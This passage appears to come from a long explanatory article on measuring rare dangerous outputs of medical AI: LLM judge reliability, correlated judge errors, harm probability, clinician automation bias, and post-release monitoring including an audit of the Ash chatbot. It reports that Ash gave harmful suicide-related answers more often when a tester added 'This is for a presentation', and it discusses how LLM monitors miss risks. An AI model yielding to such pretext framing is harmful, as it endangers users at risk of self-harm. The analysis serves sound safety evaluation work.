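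When a class is rare, overall agreement barely reflects how well a judge detects it. If 1 output in 10,000 were dangerous, a judge that passed every output would agree with the truth 99.99% of the time. Its kappa would be zero, because chance would produce the same agreement. But kappa can still be high for a judge that misses every dangerous answer if the judge also grades quality. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 answers are good, 3,999 are mediocre and one is dangerous. A judge that grades every answer correctly except the dangerous one has a kappa above 0.999 and a sensitivity of zero for dangerous answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and likewise found that simple agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

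Judges who agree on accuracy can also disagree on how severe the harm is. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), two LLM judges assessed 1,500 pairs of observations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.856 for accuracy but 0.369 for severity of harm.

Agreement with physicians is also poor evidence of a judge's accuracy if the physicians are following a bad rubric. In *IatroBench*, the main judge agreed with one physician about as well as two physicians agreed with each other on 100 responses, with kappas of 0.571 and 0.578. But it gave a score of zero to 477 of 551 responses in which another LLM, using a more detailed evaluation, had found harm from omission. This was partly because the rubric treated a refusal as nearly harmless if it referred the patient to usable help. Physicians did not confirm the 477 as errors, so they are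 only disagreements between two models.

### Panels of judges

Judges are improving, and a better one would raise far fewer false alarms. If the judge in the opening example had a specificity of 99.99%, it would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999, and a physician could read every flagged output in about 16 hours. To show that a judge is this specific, the tester would need it to grade about 30,000 acceptable outputs without a false alarm, and would have to repeat the check whenever the judge changed. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 percentage points takes around 100 real severe failures, which is as many as all million outputs in the example contain.

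Another proposal is to combine several judges so that their mistakes might cancel out. In *DistressBench*, a panel of judges agreed with individual clinicians better than the clinicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.732 versus 0.640). This is a strong result, but it again measures overall agreement rather than the detection of rare dangers.

In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) used a jury of five small and medium-sized open models to score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. They took the median score for each kind and called an answer "Critical" if any median reached 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The jury flagged 13.4% of answers to one set of exam questions and 2.9% of answers to questions about research abstracts. No physician checked the labels, so the jury's sensitivity and specificity are unknown. A jury with 97% specificity would flag about 3% of answers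 even if none were dangerous.

Using the median score keeps one or two eccentric judges from skewing the result, but it also hides a danger that only one or two of the five notice. If each judge independently spotted a rare kind of mistake 40% of the time, a majority would spot it only 32% of the time.

*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), which Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite to justify using a jury, found an alpha of 0.042 between nine LLM judges. Each judge was consistent with itself over three runs, but the judges scored the same 120 items very differently from one another. The items were based on videos, not medical answers, so the figure may be a poor guide to clinical grading. The four judges in VERA-MH, which had a detailed clinical rubric, reached an agreement of 0.78. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's own jurors fell in between, with score correlations from 0.23 to 0.53.

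Judges can disagree over scores and still tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same formula as for repeated prompts, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with that correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task.

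A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations for labelling shop products were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Neither study involved medicine, where the correlation between judges could be higher or lower.

Even a moderate correlation between graders' errors has a large effect on the measured rate of rare failures. Suppose two graders, each as accurate as the one in the opening example, must both flag an output before it counts. If their errors are independent, they will both flag 81 real failures and about 100 acceptable outputs, compared with 9,999 false alarms from one grader. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they will both flag about 85 real failures and nearly 4,000 acceptable outputs. The apparent failure rate would then be about 0.4%, still 40 times the true rate.

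Kohli found that asking LLM judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and that choosing one judge from each model family didn't make their errors independent. Human graders' errors overlapped less. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so a tester with nine LLM judges would probably gain more from adding a clinician than a tenth model.

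## How often does a dangerous output lead to patient harm?

Even a perfect grader would measure only the rate of dangerous outputs. Many of these outputs never injure anyone, because the user ignores the advice, a pharmacist or doctor steps in, or the patient happens to tolerate the mistake.

Engineers who follow ISO 14971, the device-risk standard, can split the path to an injury into two steps. P1 is the probability that a hazard leads to a hazardous situation, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm, so

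probability of harm = P1 × P2.

If the hazard is a dangerous answer, P1 depends on whether someone acts on it before anybody intervenes, and P2 depends largely on the patient. The hypothetical service that gives ten million answers a day produces 36,500 dangerous ones a year. Those answers injure 365 people if P1 and P2 are both 10%, but only about four if both are 1%. Testing more outputs can't show which figure is closer.

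The same advice can be harmless to one person and fatal to another. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), graders therefore use a seven-point scale to rate how likely an answer is to harm a particular user, and rate the severity of the potential harm separately. Some chatbot studies don't assess likelihood; *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, for example, considers only how bad the consequences would be if the patient followed the answer.

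P2 also has to be the probability of injury among people who act on dangerous answers, not among all users. Suppose 90% of users are healthy and have a good doctor. They have a 1% chance of acting on a dangerous answer and a 1% chance of injury if they do. The other 10% are seriously ill and have nobody else to ask, and for them both chances are 50%. Averaged over all users, each probability is 5.9%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.35%. The true probability of injury is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, about seven times as high.

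### A simulation of chatbots and suicidal users

*Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework*, a 2025 preprint, estimates P1 and P2 for a chatbot that may be talking to a suicidal user. The researchers tested 14 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 270 million to 70 billion weights. The models had to recognise suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy, and interactions that resembled therapy, each as a separate task.

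Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the test data, and psychiatrists checked them. Gemini did well on neutral and non-therapeutic material but often made errors in the examples of suicidal thoughts and therapy-like interactions, which matter most here. Among the models tested, larger ones generally did better, with notable exceptions.

The researchers used each model's false-negative rate, the share of cases it missed, to help estimate the two probabilities. P1 ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and P2 from 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.6 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two highest values gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 400,000. The table shows all four combinations of the lowest and highest values, and what each would mean for a service with ten million uses a day if the estimates applied to each use.

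| P1 | P2 | Probability of harm | Expected frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Highest | 1 in 400,000 | 25 a day |
| Highest | Lowest | 1 in 54 million | one every 5 days |
| Lowest | Highest | 1 in 5.2 billion | one every 17 months |
| Lowest | Lowest | 1 in 700 billion | one every 190 years |

The extremes may come from different models or tasks, so the top and bottom rows may not apply to any single system. But a regulator would probably withdraw a product with the top row's result and ignore the risk from one with the bottom row's.

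The tests supplied the false-negative rates, but other inputs must account for much of why P1 is so small. By the rule of three, it would take about 150 million failure-free tests to establish a rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ directly. P2 is even harder to measure by testing, because a synthetic user can't come to harm. Whoever estimates it has to assume, or take from other research, how often a missed warning changes what a suicidal person does and how often someone else steps in.

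The result changes in proportion to each of these inputs. If missed warnings lead to injury three times as often as assumed, the probability of harm is three times as high. Suppose three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three are wrong by the full factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 27. If their errors are independent, and each factor of three is a 95% limit, the combined 95% limit is a factor of about 7 (3^√3).

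Newer chatbots may also miss different warning signs. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading chatbots are getting better at detecting overt suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle cues over longer periods. The preprint presents simulation as a way to make assumptions explicit and find where real-world evidence is needed. Its simulation is more convincing for that purpose than as an estimate of how many people a chatbot will harm.

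### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

*First, do NOHARM* points out that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. If dangerous answers occur at a rate *f* and reviewers catch a share *c* of them, dangerous answers get past review at a rate of *f*(1 − *c*). Review therefore cuts the rate a hundredfold if reviewers catch 99% of dangerous answers, but only by half if they catch 50%.

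*Black Box Warning* cites an older example from patient care, in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, so they caught about three-quarters of the errors. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Review at that level helps, but catching the same share of errors would only reduce a failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000.

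Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It can lead people to abandon a correct judgement when the software is wrong, or to miss a problem the software failed to flag. These two types of error come from a classification by Mosier and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) uses.

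Recent trials have measured the effect by planting errors in AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

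Those averages include three cases in which both groups could consult unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who were offered wrong advice correctly diagnosed about 62% of the remaining cases. Consulting the advice was voluntary, so the effect on physicians who read it may have been larger.

Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and traffic light based on the average of three LLMs from different families. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such warnings are promising for mistakes that other models can detect. But LLMs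 often make the same mistakes, and if all three missed one, the light would be green and the physician might check less carefully than with no light.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that arose naturally. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing a response with citations from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

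The results look worse when only CORA's mistakes are counted. By the study's figures, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31. In the other 44, they had started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. So when CORA was wrong, the physicians' final answer was right about a third of the time, compared with about half before they saw CORA's answer.

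Citations seemed to make physicians much more likely to abandon a correct answer. They kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no supporting citation. A citation that looks relevant is a poor safeguard if it leads physicians to stop checking. However, Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so part of the difference may be because physicians were less sure of themselves, and found the citations more convincing, on harder questions.

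### Why rarer errors may be caught less often

All of these errors were common. The planted errors affected half of the recommendations, and CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight. A clinician who sees a dangerous answer once in several years may be much less alert.

One reason is how people allocate their attention, which Parasuraman and Manzey use to explain over-reliance on automation (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). It makes sense to give less attention to a source that is nearly always right. If 1 answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a physician who spends one extra minute on each answer will spend nearly 1,700 extra hours for every dangerous answer encountered. The checks would also catch lesser errors, but few hospitals would pay for that much time to prevent one severe failure.

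If reviewers catch a smaller share of dangerous answers after a model improves, this could cancel the benefit of the better model. Suppose a developer reduces dangerous answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but reviewers who used to catch 90% of them stop catching any. Both before and after the change, 1 in 10,000 answers is dangerous and gets past review.

A run of good advice may also build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong, and the least experienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment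 doesn't show how much of this drop was due to the first ten suggestions, because every reader saw them.

Other evidence suggests that rarer errors don't always do more damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Twelve of those 120 (10%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. In the CORA study, where errors were five times as common, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of 92 cases (18%). The tasks were very different, though, and a pathologist can check a prediction directly against the tissue image.

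None of these studies involved error rates as low as those at issue here, and a direct test would take a lot of physician time. Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains an error, physicians would have to review 100,000 answers, which is about 8,300 hours of work at five minutes each. At 1 in 100,000, they would have to review ten million answers. A hospital could plant extra errors in routine work and intercept them before they reached a patient, but staff who knew that errors were being planted would probably be more alert than usual.

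### NOHARM's trial of 101 physicians

Most severe errors on the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, so a clinician reviewing AI output has to supply what is missing as well as catch mistakes. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but those drafts had so many errors that reviewers had good reason to look for them.

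The NOHARM researchers ran a randomized trial with generalist physicians from academic and community practices across the United States. They recruited 105 and analysed 101, excluding two who didn't finish and two whose time per case was extreme. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's consultations, two under each of three conditions. They could use internet searches and reference works but no AI in one condition, a chat interface to GPT-5.4 in another, and any resource, including AI products of their choice, in the third. The order varied between physicians.

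An LLM judge scored the 606 plans against the specialists' ratings, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of a plan's rated actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Both weight actions by the seriousness of their consequences, so a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

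Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. The researchers describe the gains as modest, and physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. Physicians who actually used AI did better than those who didn't, but that comparison wasn't randomized, so the gap may partly reflect differences in skill or case difficulty.

Physicians who used the GPT-5.4 chat sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations it made. If they had included all its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone. Physicians also proposed appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, so they can correct some of its omissions.

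The trial had no planted errors, so it doesn't show how often physicians would have rejected dangerous advice. Physicians who ignore much of an AI's advice will act on fewer of its errors, but their patients will also miss out on good advice. Earlier trials also had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their management decisions but made them slower.

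### Members of the public

People who consult a chatbot at home often have no clinician to check its answers, and may misunderstand good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action, such as going to an emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

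When tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement.

The gap also shows that counting only dangerous outputs can miss harm. Someone may leave out an important symptom and get an answer that is reasonable for the symptoms described, or may overlook the one sentence that says to go to hospital. A grader could pass every answer in such a conversation, and the patient could still be harmed. A P1 × P2 calculation that starts only from dangerous answers could therefore underestimate the number of injuries.

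The participants were responding to invented scenarios, and a person in real pain may ask more questions or act sooner. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether they are, but not how often sick people follow dangerous advice. Researchers can't ethically give sick people such advice to find out, so that evidence has to come from real use.

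## What can monitoring after release detect?

More patients can use a popular AI system in a day than most trials enrol in a year. These patients have real symptoms, ask in their own words and sometimes act on the answers, so monitoring them can in principle show how often dangerous advice injures people. But someone has to notice the injuries, connect them with the software, and estimate how many would have happened anyway.

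### What the records need to contain

Investigators need to know what output the patient received from the system. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts for AI failures the meetings where doctors review deaths and complications. Its checklist covers the model version, system prompt and settings active at the time, the prompts and outputs, and what the user did. It also covers whether staff used an approved tool or a consumer chatbot their hospital had not approved.

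To find out what happened to a patient after the AI answered, someone has to link the log of answers to later medical records, perhaps at another hospital, or to a death certificate. Often nobody can do this, because the company that runs a chatbot has the conversations and hospitals have the outcomes.

Investigators also need a denominator, the number of times people used the system. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine-learning software to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In the three years before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026). After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten patients were reportedly injured by November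 2025.

Reports may have risen after 2021 partly because surgeons used TruDi far more often or became more willing to report problems. Without the number of operations, nobody can calculate a rate for either period. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*).

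Even a correct rate of harm means little without a comparison. If 50 of every 100,000 users of a triage chatbot come to severe harm, the chatbot may be dangerous, or it may be helping people who would otherwise have done worse. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, propose a measure called P(harm). It is the probability that a patient has an outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and it applies to one version of a model in one kind of clinical work. They stress that P(harm) doesn't show how much of the harm the AI caused unless there is a valid comparison group. Few trials could supply one. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three FDA-cleared AI devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

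### How long it takes to notice a doubling

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to sort patients by urgency, and 1 in 10,000 encounters ends in a serious delay to treatment. An update then doubles the rate to 2 in 10,000. In 90,000 encounters, the hospitals should expect 9 serious delays at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If they raise an alarm at 15 or more delays, they have a 4% chance of a false alarm at the old rate and a 79% chance of detecting the doubling. This roughly meets the usual standard of at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

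At 1,000 encounters a day, the test takes three months, during which the update causes about nine extra delays. If staff report only a tenth of the delays, the hospitals need 900,000 encounters to collect as many reports. That takes two and a half years, during which the update causes about 90 extra delays. By then the vendor may well have replaced the model.

The reporting rate may be lower than one in ten. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that over 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records never reach official reports. At a 5% reporting rate, the same test would take almost five years.

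The share of delays that staff report also has to stay constant. If a news story leads them to report 20% of delays instead of 10%, the count doubles even though the system is no more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the hospitals know the old rate. If they have to measure it on similar patients treated without the AI, they need about 185,000 encounters in each group, even if staff report every delay.

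### Watching the count as it grows

Hospitals don't have to wait for a fixed number of encounters. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates the evidence after every patient. Let *p*₀ be the acceptable event rate and *p*₁ the higher rate that the hospitals want to detect. The chart starts at *S*₀ = 0, and after encounter *t* it moves to

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ),

where *W*ₜ is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if an event occurred and ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] if it didn't. The hospitals raise an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen level, *h*. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long good record can't build up credit that would hide a later problem.

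In the example, each serious delay adds 0.693 to the chart and each uneventful encounter subtracts 0.0001. It therefore takes about 6,900 uneventful encounters to cancel one delay. The choice of *h* is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection:

| Alarm level *h* | Average encounters before a false alarm | Average encounters to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 530,000 | 53,000 |
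| 3.47 | 1.16 million | 71,000 |
| 4.16 | 2.45 million | 88,000 |

Repeating the fixed test on every new block of 90,000 encounters would give a false alarm about every 2.2 million encounters. It would take 114,000 encounters on average to detect a doubling that began at the start of a block. A CUSUM with *h* at 4.16 gives fewer false alarms and detects the doubling sooner. A CUSUM also reacts much faster to a large change. With *h* at 3.47, it would detect a tenfold increase after about 6,000 encounters.

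A hospital can also give each patient a separate *p*₀ based on age and illness, so that a run of very sick patients doesn't set off the alarm. But a CUSUM counts only the events that people enter in it, so if staff report a tenth of the delays, detection still takes about ten times as many encounters.

### What device reports contain

Much of the available data on harm from medical devices comes from individual reports. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain events, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. For years, these reports went into an FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

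*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Nearly two-thirds concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter. This doesn't mean they are the most dangerous devices, because their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device.

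The reports are often too incomplete to investigate. None of the 943 gave the event's location, and about a third gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Only two reports were classed as deaths, and in both, the family member who reported the death did not indicate that the device had caused it.

The categories can also hide serious problems. Two reports on a remote heart monitoring system described failures to send emergency alerts, which could be fatal if they happened again, but the database lists both as malfunctions. In another case, a patient had a negative result from software that analyses heart scans, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterisation. The report was classed as an injury, which Babic and colleagues consider misleading because the company found that one of its analysts had made the mistake. For the patient, though,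 the product's answer was still wrong.

Some faults cannot be detected from any single report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. No single patient's outcome can show that the device is wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Finding the fault requires comparing all the predictions with the outcomes.

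A lack of reports isn't good evidence of safety either. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices and found nothing on 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, including 22 of those 826. Ren and colleagues matched reports by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some, but anyone else using the databases would face the same difficulty. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the naming system for devices has no codes for AI, so researchers have to pick out the relevant reports by hand.

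Some monitoring problems affect all medical devices. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of summary reports, in which a manufacturer covers many events at once. The FDA said it had ended the practice in 2019 but kept allowing it through exemptions that it never made public. In 11% of these reports, the manufacturer wrongly stated that there was only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

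In March 2026, the FDA launched a single database for reports on all the products it regulates. It planned for the database to replace MAUDE by the end of May and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Faster publication should help researchers, but the launch didn't change what companies have to submit (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to monitor devices that use generative AI. It has also contracted ECRI, a nonprofit, to help develop ways of evaluating AI devices in real use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's own network for reporting device problems has begun to receive reports about AI.

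### What drug safety can teach, and where it falls short

Doctors have collected reports of suspected drug side effects for decades. In 2021, Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for similar work on algorithms in healthcare. Balendran and colleagues described what it could borrow from drug safety monitoring. Anyone who comes into contact with a system, including patients, could report a problem, and each report would identify the software version and describe the circumstances. A standard vocabulary would help hospitals recognise that they had seen the same fault. Developers would publish updated safety reports at intervals after release, as drug companies do.

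Drug safety specialists grade how likely a drug is to have caused an event, from "certain" to "unlikely". For AI, investigators who still have the conversation and the same version of the system could rerun the case with parts removed or replaced to see which part was responsible.

Harm from omissions is harder to trace because it looks like ordinary illness, and it may not show up in the totals either. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about chest pain, 10,000 of them die of heart attacks whatever it answers, and falsely reassuring answers cause 100 more deaths. The yearly total typically varies by about 100 by chance alone, so the extra deaths would not stand out.

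Doctors could find some of these deaths by asking patients' families about chatbots, if they thought to ask. A patient usually knows the name of a prescribed drug, and the pharmacy has a record of it, but patients rarely learn that AI contributed to their diagnosis or treatment (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026, *PROACTIVE-AI*). Patients can't report software if they don't know it read their scans. Someone who consults a chatbot at home knows they used it, but may never tell a doctor.

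Reports work best for detecting harm that is unusual, appears quickly and is easy to connect with a visible product. A single report can reveal a new hazard, as the bromide report did. Investigators have to look for harm themselves to estimate how often it occurs.

### Looking for harm in the records

After release, clinicians can review a sample of the system's work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI tool that drafts clinic notes from recorded consultations. They checked 356 of the 7,545 notes for additions, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. This is a practical way to find common errors, but by the rule of three, even a random sample of 356 notes with no severe errors would only exclude rates above about 1 in 119.

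Automatic triggers make the search more efficient by selecting records in which harm is more likely. Suppose 10 of 100,000 patients suffer severe harm after an AI system advises them to stay at home. Nine of the ten go back to hospital within a week, as do 2% of the other patients. Physicians who read the records of everyone who returned would find those nine cases in about 2,000 records. A random sample of 2,000 records would have an 82% chance of containing none of the ten.

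This kind of trigger can find omissions, because it starts from what happened to the patient and doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the software. It misses patients who die at home or go to a different hospital. LLMs may be able to read records for signs of harm that a simple rule would miss, though their own errors would affect the count.

A system's success can also make its performance data misleading. If a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors prevent the deterioration, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study showing that this effect can make a useful model appear to get worse. Retraining the model on those outcomes might damage it.

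El Arab and colleagues reviewed research on how clinical AI performs after development. They screened 628 papers and included 18, but only a few of these monitored a system in live use. Most of the others simulated monitoring, tested models before deployment or examined how hospitals organise oversight. The live studies came from high-income settings and mostly concerned radiology. All the LLM studies took place before deployment, so the review contains no evidence about how well monitoring works for LLM systems in routine care.

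The review covered only peer-reviewed papers in English up to February 2026, so it left out preprints and companies' own reports. Some companies may monitor their products much more closely than the published research suggests, but outsiders can't check monitoring that a company doesn't publish.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

*Beyond Simulations* is an unusually detailed example of monitoring an LLM in real use. It covers Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. They took a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, half from September 2025 and half from December.

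Ash has two ways of responding to a risk of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot can suggest a crisis line, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with similar information. The audit looked for conversations in which the user was at risk and neither response occurred. An LLM judge screened every conversation four times. When it found a possible risk that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement.

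| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis information given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The psychologists found no cases of suicide risk without crisis information. All three missed cases concerned self-harm. In one, the user's last message contained the letters "SH", which probably meant self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but didn't name a crisis line. In the third, Ash helped the user calm down but gave no crisis information. That user later commented that the urge to cut had gone away.

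The chatbot, Ash, and the classifier compensated well for each other's misses. One user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close it was. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but *Beyond Simulations* reports that Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis information.

It is fairer to measure the three misses against only the conversations with a real risk, because Ash couldn't fail in this way in the others. The psychologists confirmed 80 such conversations, and the judge and the classifier both flagged another 456, which nobody checked. If all 456 were real, the failure rate was 3 in 536, or 0.56%. Across all 20,000 conversations, the rate was 0.015%, which is lower because most users weren't at risk.

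| Conversations counted | Number | Upper bound for all misses (3 found) | Upper bound for missed suicide risk (0 found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 0.039% | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.97% | 0.38% |
| At risk, at most | 536 | 1.4% | 0.56% |

The last bound is too low because some of the 536 conversations concerned only self-harm. If half of them did, the bound on missed suicide risk would be about 1.1%, or 1 in 90.

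The choice of denominator also affects the paper's main conclusion, that tests greatly overstate the failure rate in real use. Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of test prompts about suicide and self-harm, and to 10% after the tester added "This is for a presentation". It also gave direct answers to 11.3% of suicide-related questions in another set, though some of those were harmless requests for statistics. These rates are far above 0.015%, but every test prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, so the comparable rate from real use is 0.56%, which is within the range of the test results.

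The tests and the audit also measured different things. The tests checked whether Ash, running without its classifier, would give harmful information or answer directly. On two easier test sets, it gave a safe answer at least 99.8% of the time. The audit checked whether the complete product offered crisis information, so a conversation could pass even if Ash had given harmful advice along with a crisis line's number.

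A bigger uncertainty is that nobody read the 19,200 conversations the judge hadn't flagged. The paper acknowledges that this makes its failure rate a lower bound. Suppose the judge missed 10% of at-risk conversations, or about 60. If the chatbot and the classifier had missed the same ones, perhaps because the users' wording was obscure, the failure rate would be about 11% instead of 0.56%. That is a worst case, but LLMs tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

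The lack of misses in December may reflect an improvement in Ash, a less sensitive search or chance. All three misses came from the September batch, in which one flag from the judge's four runs was enough for a review. In December, the judge had to flag a conversation three times, and a message as ambiguous as "SH" might not have met that standard.

Slingshot AI could settle much of this by having psychologists read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 3,000 and found no misses, there would probably be no more than about 18 among all 19,200. The audit would show what Ash said to people at risk, but someone would have to follow up with those users to find out whether any later came to harm.

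## How much evidence should be required before release?

Monitoring finds harm only after patients have been exposed to it, so someone has to decide how much evidence to require before release. Some critics want strict proof before any patient relies on a system. Others would release it in stages under doctors' supervision, compare it with the care patients get now, or ask for a written argument that connects tests, safeguards and monitoring. A regulator can combine these approaches, but they often lead to different decisions when evidence about rare failures is limited.

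### A numerical limit

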